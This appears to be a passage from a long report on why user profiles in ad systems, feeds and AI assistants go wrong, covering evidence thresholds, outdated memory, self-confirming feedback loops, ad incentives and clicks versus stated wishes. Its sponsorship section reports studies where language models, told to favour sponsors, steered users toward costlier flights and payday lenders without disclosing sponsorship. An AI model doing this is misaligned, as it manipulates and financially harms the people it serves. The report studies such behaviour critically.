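The thresholds in PersonaMem-v3 are high. Suppose Nadia watches two hiking videos every day for the 30 days the records cover, but never likes or saves one. Her 60 views earn 30 points, but hiking needs 50 to count as a long-term preference. The procedure could record it as a short-term intention, but would then treat a lasting interest as one that will soon expire.

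Jiang and colleagues chose these thresholds by trial on their own data and don't report how many real preferences they lost. The users don't exist as individuals, so they couldn't be asked. The choice is reasonable for a benchmark, where a missing preference does little harm but a false one would make a test question unfair. An assistant using the same thresholds would miss many things its user would want it to know.

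The best available indication of the downside comes from the survey that Fostiropoulos and colleagues used to check their measures. Their evidence rule is much more lenient. It accepts an interest supported by two explicit acts, three long views, or one explicit act and two long views, unless there are too many skips or dislikes. They compared the interests that language models inferred with those the users had reported, and separately checked whether the evidence each model cited satisfied the rule.

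| Model | Inferred interests that matched users' reports | Inferred interest categories with enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 57.1% | 25.0% |

The two columns count interests differently, so comparing them gives only rough percentages. If they were directly comparable, the evidence rule would discard at least 46% of GPT-OSS-120B's correct guesses and at least 8% of DeepSeek-R1's, even if every guess it kept was correct. The models scored about equally well against users' own reports but very differently under the evidence rule, which suggests that many of the rejected interests were real and the model had failed to cite enough evidence for them.

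Showing the model more of the history at once can avoid some of this loss. In another test, the researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B 200 events at once instead of 50. Its coverage of the interests that the evidence could support rose from 86.0% to 96.8%, while the number of interests it proposed fell from 109 to 49.

A longer history doesn't help people who generate little data. Both benchmarks selected users with plenty of activity, but someone who opens an app twice a week may never perform 20 explicit acts on any subject. A fixed threshold would leave that person's profile almost empty while filling in the profile of someone who scrolls for hours. Lowering the threshold for everyone would bring back the errors it was meant to prevent, so a better rule would give more weight to acts that clearly distinguish interested people from others. One message from Nadia saying she hikes every weekend should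 count for more than a hundred videos she may only have left playing.

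## Errors from old evidence and changing tastes

If Nadia tells an assistant that she hikes every weekend, her message is strong evidence about her this month but much weaker evidence in three years. Little is known about how old the contents of advertising profiles are. The evidence on AI assistants is better. In several tests from 2026, they often kept acting on outdated facts and preferences, even when they had been given newer evidence. A profile can also stay wrong because a system mostly shows people what it already predicts they will like, and in theory the system can change their tastes until the profile is right.

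### Three ways to go out of date

Facts about a user can change. If Nadia moves from Seattle to Portland, the system should update her current city, but it does not have to delete the old one. *PACMI* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, points out that an outdated memory may still be valid as history. For example, Nadia might ask for the name of a restaurant she used to like in Seattle.

An interest can be temporary from the start. In Meta's review, users said this of 29% of the interests they rejected. For example, someone who spends a week comparing watches for a father's birthday may never look at watches again.

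Users can also show no sign of an interest for months and still have it. Nadia hikes every summer but looks up nothing about it in winter. Suppose she spent one week in August shopping for a watch and another planning hikes. By January, the two weeks look much the same in her history, but the system should keep only the interest in hiking.

### How old are advertising profiles?

Bashir and colleagues compared people's profiles from Facebook, BlueKai, eXelate and Google with up to 100 days of their browsing history. They checked which of the visited sites carried each company's trackers and calculated how much of each profile those visits could explain. For the median participant, browsing explained less than 9% of the interests listed by Facebook, BlueKai and eexelate. It explained 30% of those listed by Google, or 45% when the researchers added Google searches.

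Some of the unexplained interests probably came from older behavior, but the study cannot show how many. About a fifth of the participants had no more than ten days of browsing history to compare with their profiles. Companies also have other sources, so an interest inferred yesterday from a participant's phone activity would count as unexplained. An interest that matches a recent visit may also be wrongly attributed to that visit, since it may have been in the profile for years.

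Google's higher share could mean that Google removes old interests more actively, but Google also has trackers on more sites. Bashir and colleagues suspected that Facebook let its profiles grow indefinitely, but they could not check because their data came from a single moment.

Reitinger and colleagues followed 158 people's Google profiles for only a week. Across 46,457 saved copies of Google's settings page, the number of entries changed from one copy to the next about 10% of the time, and it stayed the same all week for only two people. Google both added and removed entries. Counting every different entry that appeared during the week, the median participant had 34% more than at the start.

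Some new interests may have come from pages people had just read. In 41% of cases where new interests appeared, at least one of them matched the broad topic of a page read in the previous five minutes or so. The share fell to 8% for topics at the third level of detail. Broad topics such as "Arts & Entertainment" cover so many pages that some matches were probably coincidences.

A frequently updated profile can still be out of date, since Google could add interests every hour and keep a wrong one for years. Frequent updates may even fill a profile with passing interests. A week of observation is too short to show how long entries last.

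### Letting old evidence fade

A simple way to limit the influence of old evidence is to count each event for less as it ages:

weight = 2^(-t/h)

Here t is the age of the event and h is its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its weight. With a half-life of 30 days, an event from today has a weight of 1 and one from 90 days ago has a weight of 0.125.

Suppose it is May. Nadia searched for toddler products 20 times when her sister visited 90 days ago, and for garden furniture 3 times today. With a half-life of 30 days, the toddler searches have a total weight of 2.5 and the furniture searches 3, so furniture ranks slightly higher. Nadia also made 20 searches about hiking last August, 270 days ago, and hiking season is about to start again.

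| Nadia's searches | Weight, h = 7 days | Weight, h = 30 days | Weight, h = 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden furniture, 3 today | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Toddler products, 20 from 90 days ago | 0.003 | 2.5 | 16.9 |
| Hiking, 20 from 270 days ago | almost 0 | 0.04 | 12.0 |

With a half-life of a week, nearly everything except today's searches loses its weight. With a half-life of a year, hiking still counts, but the system still treats toddlers as Nadia's main interest. No half-life can put hiking above toddlers, because there are just as many toddler searches and they are more recent. The system would need other information, such as whether the searches return every summer. It could also use different half-lives for different evidence, with a short one for shopping and no decay for a birth date or a correction the user made by hand.

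Gradually discounting old evidence is too slow when a fact changes suddenly. Suppose Nadia has mentioned Seattle twice a week for a year, and each mention loses half its weight every 30 days. Those mentions have a total weight of about 12, while her first message about a new lease in Portland has a weight of 1. A friend could infer the move from that message alone, but the system will take about a month to switch cities, even if she then mentions Portland twice a week and never mentions Seattle again.

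### Do assistants notice a change?

Language models could do better than a formula, because they can infer from a new lease that the user has moved. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference with 400 invented scenarios hidden in long chat histories. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then asked whether the user still cycled to work, requested a bike maintenance plan as if the user did, and requested a commute plan without mentioning the cycling or the injury.

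In half of the scenarios, the new information concerned the same fact as the old, as when someone in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, it affected a different fact, as in the example of the leg and cycling. The table compares the best existing model with CUPMem, a memory system the researchers built.

| Type of change and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|
| Same fact, direct question | 92% | 91% |
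| Same fact, false assumption | 30% | 78% |
| Same fact, no hint | 71% | 32% |
| Knock-on effect, direct question | 69% | 89% |
| Knock-on effect, false assumption | 14% | 75% |
| Knock-on effect, no hint | 55% | 43% |
| Average | 55.2% | 68.0% |

Gemini usually recognized a change when asked about it, but went along with most requests that assumed nothing had changed. CUPMem decides which older notes are still valid as soon as new information arrives, and avoids relying on the others when it answers. The approach looks promising because CUPMem used GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model that scored 8.7% without it. But CUPMem did worse than Gemini on requests that gave no hint of a change, which are probably the most common kind in ordinary use.

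Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the newer evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions. Even when it did, its answers were wrong 56% of the time. When new information arrived and LightMem found the outdated note, it identified the note as needing an update only 3.3% of the time.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, although the user could be on vacation. The cyclist with the broken leg may also have stopped riding only temporarily, so a system that deleted the cycling note would be wrong again once the leg healed.

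*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences rather than facts, using 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but doesn't say so. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to choose the response that suits her new preference from five options. One of the other options suits her old preference.

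The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by an average of only 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated option 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen evenly among the wrong answers. Missed changes therefore explain only a small part of the low scores. The test was also unusually hard, because it included only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the chat history.

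The researchers gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. When given only the relevant conversations, the models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. This suggests that the models had trouble inferring the change, even when they did not have to search for the evidence. People can usually infer it. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the life event, at least two of the three chose the expected new preference for 87% of 60 sampled questions.

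Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.8% when it received only the ten most recent messages, an extreme version of a short half-life.

An assistant also shouldn't assume that every big event changes what someone likes. Li, Paranjape and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about new experiences they had planned. Before each one, participants rated six preferences it might affect, and they rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement could be noise, since people don't always answer the same question the same way, so the true rate for planned events may be lower. Unplanned events such as an illness could have larger effects.

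### Changes in how people want to be helped

People can also change their minds about how an assistant should behave. For example, after an assistant sends a message too early, a user may want it to ask before sending others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on such changes in *Why Bother Me Again?*, using four simulated users over 99 sessions each. Twenty preferences changed during the test, and an assistant scored a point only if it chose correctly both before and after a change.

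| What the assistant had | Correct before and after the change |
|---|---|
| No memory | 11.2% |
| Three systems that search stored memories | 10.8–15.0% |
| A file of notes that it always read in full | 25.4% |
| The correct preference | 98.3% |

Even 25.4% is a poor score. Random choices were right about 45% of the time in the main test, so they would be right twice in a row roughly 20% of the time. Assistants without memory did worse than random choices because they tended to repeat the same default behavior.

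In one case, a user objected to an unrequested reminder from the assistant. All the memory systems stored the objection, but the three search systems failed to retrieve it when the assistant next had to decide whether to contact the user. One of them retrieved the unwanted reminder instead. The assistant with the notes file saw the objection and made the right choice, but it sometimes applied a preference in the wrong setting. When a user asked it in a personal conversation to handle one task at a time, it usually did so at work too, where the user preferred something else.

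### Profiles that confirm themselves

A profile can become outdated because the person changed, but it can also remain wrong because of how the system collects new evidence. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which what a system shows people affects what they do, their behavior becomes its data, and the data determine what it shows them next.

Suppose Nadia likes gardening and hiking equally, but her feed shows her 90 gardening videos and 10 hiking videos. If she finishes half of each, she will have 45 gardening views and 5 hiking views. A system that only counts views will infer that she much prefers gardening and may show her even less hiking. Dividing each topic's views by the number of videos shown would correct this, since both rates are 50%. But if the feed stops showing her hiking videos altogether, the system can't calculate a new rate for hiking.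 Data on other topics will keep arriving, so her profile will look up to date even though its hiking estimate is old.

A field experiment on a short-video platform suggests that this happens in practice. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. The platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. The group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

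According to the researchers, the platform had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the platform then recommended more such videos. Occasionally showing people things outside their profile could therefore correct some errors. But the experiment measured what people watched, and they may regret watching some of it. The campaign could also have created some of the interest it seemed to reveal.

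### When the system changes the person

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated users to study how a feed might change people's tastes. The users grew to like what the feed made easy to enjoy. Some tastes made users more predictable, so a system could get more engagement from users who had them.

A system trained to maximize long-term engagement pushed users toward one of these tastes. It scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for a system that considered only the next choice. But when the researchers judged the same recommendations by the users' original tastes, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. They then trained a version that also had to suit the users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. Its engagement fell to 5.28, but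 its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21.

The researchers designed the simulation to reward changing users' tastes, so these numbers don't show how often real feeds change them. An ordinary audit would not detect such a change. If a feed turned Nadia into a boxing fan, she would truthfully confirm the label "boxing," and the profile's precision would go up.

People who know that a feed influences them may be able to resist by consuming less of it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows in a mathematical model that this can prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions. People must first notice the influence, which is harder when it is gradual.

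If a system can change what someone wants, its designers have to decide which version of the person it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, because he dislikes it, and gains 100 for each later one, because by then he is a believer. From the third one on, its total score is higher than if it had not converted him.

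Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he was already a believer when the system learned them, it would try to keep him one. Asking him again later might not help, because he might repeat the preference the system had maintained. The researchers compared eight possible goals for such a system and found that each either risked unwanted influence or could make the system too cautious to be useful. They still think acceptable compromises are possible, since people help one another without having solved this problem.

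The same paper describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. A system that favors recent evidence would order the food, even though Alice meant her first request to override later ones. The assistant cannot use the dates of the two requests to decide which one to follow.

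## Errors encouraged by advertising revenue

Errors from misread behavior and old evidence are accidental, but a company that sells advertising may have little reason to correct them. An advertiser can profit from a label that is wrong about most of the people it is applied to. Accuracy still has some commercial value, and the evidence that companies tolerate errors for revenue is mostly indirect. The evidence about AI assistants that carry ads is also mostly indirect. Many language models will recommend a sponsored product if their operator nudges them to, but this doesn't show that ads affect ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI denies that they do.

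### Wrong about most people and still worth buying

Suppose 10% of people want a car seat, and 30% of those labeled "Parents of toddlers" want one. If the label is used to guess who wants a car seat, it is wrong for 70% of the people who have it. But a shop that shows ads to 1,000 labeled people will reach 300 who want a car seat, compared with 100 if it picks people at random. The label triples the shop's *hit rate*, the share of its ads that reach people who want the product.

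Whether the label is worth buying depends on its price. If 1,000 untargeted ads cost $2, the shop pays 2 cents for each interested person it reaches. If 1,000 targeted ads cost $4, it pays 1.3 cents. Targeting saves money until the price reaches $6, three times the untargeted price. In general, it lowers the cost of a hit when:

targeted price / untargeted price < precision / base rate

A label with a precision of only 3% can therefore be a bargain if 0.5% of people have the attribute.

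A platform may also earn more from a looser label. Suppose 100,000 people in a country of a million want a car seat. A strict rule labels 40,000 people as wanting one and is right about 60% of them. A loose rule labels 200,000 and is right about 30%. The loose rule wrongly labels 140,000 people instead of 16,000, but it lets the platform sell targeted ads to five times as many people. A shop selling car seats may prefer the loose rule too, because 36,000 of the 160,000 people whom only that rule labels want a car seat. That is 22.5%, more than twice the 10% rate in the whole population.

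A platform that tries both a strict and a loose rule for labeling users, and keeps whichever earns more, can end up with the loose rule even if nobody at the company wants false labels or checks how many there are.

A platform's incentive to avoid these errors depends on how advertisers pay. A platform that charges for each ad shown earns the same from an uninterested person as from an interested one. If it charges only for clicks or sales, it gains little by showing ads for car seats to people who will ignore them. Caravaca and colleagues point out that irrelevant interests could hurt a platform's business by making people less likely to respond to its ads.

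### When the data costs more than it saves

Neumann and colleagues compared the benefit of targeting with its cost, using average prices from industry sources in the US and Australia. They took the benefit from their first field test, in which 59% of targeted ads reached men aged 25 to 54, 2.23 times the 26.5% expected without targeting. The last two columns below show the price divided by the number of ads that would reach these men.

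| Type of ad | 1,000 ads, untargeted | 1,000 ads, targeted | Cost per hit, untargeted | Cost per hit, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display banner | $1.67 | $4.20 | 0.63 cents | 0.71 cents |
| Video | $11.98 | $18.90 | 4.5 cents | 3.2 cents |

Targeting made each hit about 13% more expensive for banners and 29% cheaper for video, mainly because brokers charged about the same for data for both kinds of ad. The data cost an average of $1.33 per thousand ads, which nearly doubled the price of banners, for which the website received only $1.36 per thousand, but added little to the price of video ads.

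The result for banners is close. At the fees the paper assumes, targeting would start to pay for itself once the website charged about $1.90 per thousand ads. Neumann and colleagues call their figures approximate and advise each company to check its own costs. They also measure only whether an ad reached the right kind of person, not whether that person bought anything.

Targeting is harder to justify if the advertiser has to rely on the labels alone. Single labels, tested without the software that chose websites and data sources, had an average precision of only 1.35 times the base rate. The intermediaries' percentage fees alone raised the cost of targeted ads by a larger factor, so an average label would not have paid for itself at any price of ad space. A few labels did better, including the one for ages 35 to 44. It was right only 32% of the time, but this was about 1.8 times the base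 rate, enough to justify the cost for video but not for banners. An advertiser could also save some of the fees by doing more of the intermediaries' work itself.

US companies were spending an estimated $19.2 billion a year on targeting services and data by 2018. Some of that money probably went to audience labels that cost more than they saved. Buyers could not easily tell, because brokers kept their methods secret and published no comparable accuracy figures. A broker has little to gain from more accurate data if its customers can't see the difference. Trade groups proposed a disclosure label for audience data, similar to the nutrition labels on food, but it was voluntary and described where the data came from.

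### Do platforms know which labels are good?

Caravaca and colleagues argue that platforms can already tell which of their inferred interests are accurate. Their browser extension collected 1,477 ads that Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn had delivered to participants because of a listed interest. They compared participants' ratings of the interests behind these ads with their ratings of all the interests they had assessed, again counting four or five stars as relevant.

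| Platform | Ads | Relevant, all interests | Relevant, interests behind ads | Median audience, all interests | Median audience, interests behind ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 316 | 42.0% | 49.7% | 95 million | 130 million |
| Facebook | 572 | 38.6% | 61.5% | 50 million | 180 million |
| Twitter | 589 | 36.7% | 62.1% | 76 million | 151 million |

The interests that platforms used to deliver ads were clearly more relevant. Caravaca and colleagues conclude that platforms rank interests internally, hide the ranking from users and advertisers, and could delete the weak ones with little harm to their business.

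However, advertisers could have produced the same pattern. They choose which interests to target and tend to choose popular ones, as the last two columns show. People also tend to rate popular interests higher. If most advertisers pick "music" and few pick "steak sauce," the interests behind ads will look more relevant even if the platform has no information about which labels are right. The researchers accept that advertisers favor better-rated interests, but they don't separate this effect from the platform's own choices. LinkedIn had the smallest differences in both audience size and relevance, which fits the popularity explanation, but three platforms are too few to confirm it.

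The Twitter comparison has a further problem. Participants' profiles included keywords as well as general interests, but Twitter's explanations of its ads never mentioned keywords. The ads therefore reveal only the general ones, which people may rate more highly anyway. (The paper also gives 45.7% as Twitter's overall figure in one place, without explaining the difference.)

A better test would hold the advertiser's choice constant. Researchers could buy an ad aimed at everyone labeled "hiking," then ask people with the label how much they like hiking and compare those who received the ad with those who didn't. If the recipients liked hiking more, the platform must have had information that the label left out. That is quite plausible, since platforms try to predict who will respond to an ad. But a system can predict clicks well without storing an estimate of whether each label is true.

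If platforms do filter at this stage, advertisers have less reason to complain about weak labels, because their ads mostly reach the right people anyway. The false labels would stay on the user's profile.

### Categories made for selling

Advertising also limits what a profile can contain. Google's list of interests had about 2,450 categories, arranged under 26 broad topics in as many as eight levels. A platform can use such a list to sell the same audience to many advertisers, but the list leaves out much of what matters about a person. Nadia could be in "Hiking," but the list had no category for people who hike to get away from others or who already own too much gear.

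*How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, a study of 170 Google users, shows how far people's own descriptions can differ from Google's. Participants looked at up to nine of their own past searches, YouTube videos and map lookups, and labeled each with the interests they thought Google would learn from it, either choosing from Google's list or writing their own labels. Among participants with ad personalization turned on, only 700 of 2,615 labels (27%) also appeared in Google's profile of the person.

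Many of the missing labels were more specific than Google's, such as "Minecraft" or the name of a Taylor Swift album. Some were too general, such as "Comedy." Others were subjects that Google kept out of advertising under its rules, such as Christianity and depression, so the gaps partly reflect limits meant to protect users.

The 27% comes from participants' guesses about what Google would learn from a single activity, which might have been unusual for them, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of Google's labels. Most participants found the actual labels at least somewhat accurate. Participants also became less concerned about Google's data collection after seeing the labels, often because the labels seemed too generic to worry about. The researchers warn that this reassurance may be misplaced, because many generic labels together can describe someone quite precisely.

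A label can be specific enough for an advertiser but too vague for an assistant. The label "hiking" is enough to sell boots, but it won't help an assistant choose between a crowded trail with a café and an empty trail without one.

### How ChatGPT's ads use conversations

An assistant can choose ads without a fixed list of categories, because a language model can interpret the conversation itself. ChatGPT's advertising has grown quickly, reaching an annual revenue rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21 it was available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

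Ads can appear below answers on the Free and Go plans. If users turn off personalization, OpenAI stops using past chats and memory to select ads, but it can still use the current conversation. Users on the Free plan can remove ads, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features. OpenAI says it keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics and gives advertisers only overall results such as total views and clicks.

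Advertisers on ChatGPT can supply "context hints" that describe conversations where their product might be relevant. A language model interprets what the user wants over several messages, and an auction then helps decide which ad to show (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*).

OpenAI's account of how it ranks ads has changed. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, the most relevant ad would come first. By October, OpenAI's help page said that the ranking also considered advertisers' bids and that the system selected ads for "expected relevance and outcomes." Advertisers can also send sales data back to the ad system, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

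Sales data can improve ads without making the inferences behind them more accurate. Suppose Nadia asks ChatGPT how to keep a two-year-old busy on a rainy day, sees an ad for wooden blocks and buys them for her niece. The sale suggests that such conversations are a good place to advertise blocks, but it doesn't show whether Nadia has a child. If the system had guessed that she was a parent, the sale would seem to confirm that guess.

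Such an error does not necessarily enter the assistant's own profile of her. OpenAI says that viewing, clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. However, if a user shares an ad with ChatGPT to ask about it, ChatGPT can refer to that conversation in later chats.

Meta uses AI chats to personalize ads across its platforms, and Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company, takes the same general approach as OpenAI and leaves the answer unchanged, according to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for ads in chatbot responses. Anthropic's model Claude has been promoted with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude," quoted in Intelligibberish's *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), though a slogan is weaker evidence than a published policy.

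### Does sponsorship change recommendations?

Most models will favor a sponsor if the company running them suggests it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. Their standing instructions encouraged them to favor airlines that paid the site a commission, but did not require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one that cost about half as much.

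Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Many models also failed to tell users that a recommendation was sponsored.

Wu and colleagues also included clues to the user's wealth, such as an occupation, in the request. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. This difference could be a reasonable way to protect the people who can least afford to overpay, but it makes errors in a profile more harmful. The graduate student whose advertising profile wrongly described her as rich would have been more likely to get the expensive recommendation.

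*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. The rate fell to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The models could evidently compare the flights fairly, but users would have to know to ask for the table.

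In another test, a user described money problems to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans. The open-weight models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted any mention of a lender's name as a promotion, so a few of these may have been warnings.

Such results can depend heavily on technical details. In the first attempt by Maier and colleagues, the model that judged the answers often ran out of space before giving a verdict, which made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be only 4.7%.

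Neither study tested ChatGPT as OpenAI runs it. OpenAI says its ads run on separate systems from the chat model, which has no access to them by default. The models in these experiments had information identifying the sponsors and instructions to favor them. The experiments are good evidence of what could happen if a company gave its assistant such instructions. To test ChatGPT, researchers could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, before and after a brand begins to advertise.

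OpenAI's promise also covers only ChatGPT's own answers. *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, a feature it began testing in September 2026 that lets people who click a business's ad talk to an agent sponsored by that business. Users will need to remember whether they are talking to ChatGPT or a sponsored agent.

### Skew is not proof of motive

A *skew* is a pattern in the results that favors the company, such as too many labels or too many expensive flights. A *motive* is a company's reason for producing or keeping that pattern. Outside audits can measure a skew but rarely reveal a motive.

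The cause of the skew is fairly clear in the flight experiments, because the researchers wrote the instructions themselves, but it is not clear for advertising profiles. Platforms could assign too many interests because loose labels earn more, because checking them is expensive, or because interests are hard to infer. Errors also occur in systems that have no advertising revenue. Caravaca and colleagues' simple browsing list earned no money, yet participants rated fewer than half of its topics as relevant. Monteiro and colleagues' research tool, which carried no ads, also mistook a job description for facts about the applicant.

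The evidence of a motive would be stronger if a company had tested a more accurate method and rejected it because revenue fell. Internal documents could show this. Outside researchers could compare the profiles one company builds for its services with and without ads, although people who pay to avoid ads may differ in other ways.

### Who uses the inference matters

Users care about the purpose of an inference as well as its accuracy. Monteiro and colleagues also asked participants how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference they rated.

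| Who would use the inference, and for what | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 |
| Third-party tools, to take actions for the user | 2.34 |

Participants felt they had chosen to deal with the platform, but not with advertisers or third-party tools. Some feared that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as a health condition or trouble managing time. They also wanted to approve each action before a tool took it. The small difference between the scores for advertisers and third-party tools may not mean much, since about half of the participants did not clearly distinguish the two.

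The subject of the inference mattered too. For advertisers, comfort averaged 2.89 for inferences about interests but only 2.09 for those about relationships.

Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the scores don't show whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose. This matters for ChatGPT, where OpenAI uses the conversation to choose an ad but the advertiser never sees the conversation. People who mainly dislike outsiders having their information might accept this, while those who dislike advertising might not. One participant found targeted ads less intrusive than an assistant that quietly changed how it talked to them.

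Ads could also leave an assistant with less information to learn from. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey in which some users of AI assistants said they would be less willing to use personalization if the assistant showed ads. If those users turned off memory, the assistant would know less about what they wanted, even if ads never influenced its answers.

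## When people's clicks and their stated wishes disagree

A feed can misjudge what people want even if it carries no ads and its designers care only about its users. Suppose Nadia tells a video app that she wants fewer celebrity videos, then watches every one it shows her to the end. Nobody else uses her phone, and the app's record is correct. Her *stated preference*, what she says she wants, conflicts with what economists call her *revealed preference*, what her behavior suggests she wants.

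Researchers have found that people's clicks and stated wishes conflict on several platforms, though the average differences are often small. Both misrepresent what people want, but in different ways, so a system can use each to check the other.

### A session run by two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. A guest absentmindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, assuming the guest loves chips. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

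Their mathematical model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue, and it leaves once it has had enough. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the time it expects to lose to the impulsive self.

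The average length of a session, and what the reflective self gains from it, are:

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested, and W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time. After each item, q is the chance that the reflective self is still interested, and p is the chance that the item appealed to the impulsive self. The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the second covers everything after that.

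Suppose each video is worth 2 to Nadia, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 90%. Her reflective self wants to watch ten videos on average and gains a net 1 from each.

| Chance that a video appeals to the impulsive self (p) | Videos watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a session would leave Nadia worse off by 9, so she stays away. If the platform measured only videos watched, its count would rise steadily until she suddenly quit.

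Session length alone can't reveal the problem. If the videos became more interesting, so that Nadia's reflective self wanted 19 of them, she would also watch 19, but her benefit would be 19 instead of 1. Content that is hard to put down can still be good for her. If p were 50% but each video were worth 2.5, Nadia would watch 11 and gain 14, more than in any row of the table.

The model shows that more use can mean less benefit, but not how often it does. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's view is the person's real preference. Someone who relaxes with celebrity videos after work could reasonably disagree. Inferring what people want from what they choose always requires some assumption of this kind about how they choose.

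### What Twitter users said about the algorithm's choices

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, reposting and lingering. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

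Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations.

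Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a feed of recent tweets. But users said they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, so the time they spent could easily have misled the company about their preferences.

The ratings show only that people liked the algorithm's political tweets less than recent tweets from accounts they followed, not that they disliked the political tweets. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

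Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person had rated highest, out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the opponents stayed about the same. A feed that follows stated wishes could therefore become more one-sided, though this result may partly reflect a lack of polite tweets from the other side among the twenty or so available. If people do want a one-sided feed, giving them one matches their preferences accurately, even if it may be bad for public debate.

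### Likes, reposts and replies

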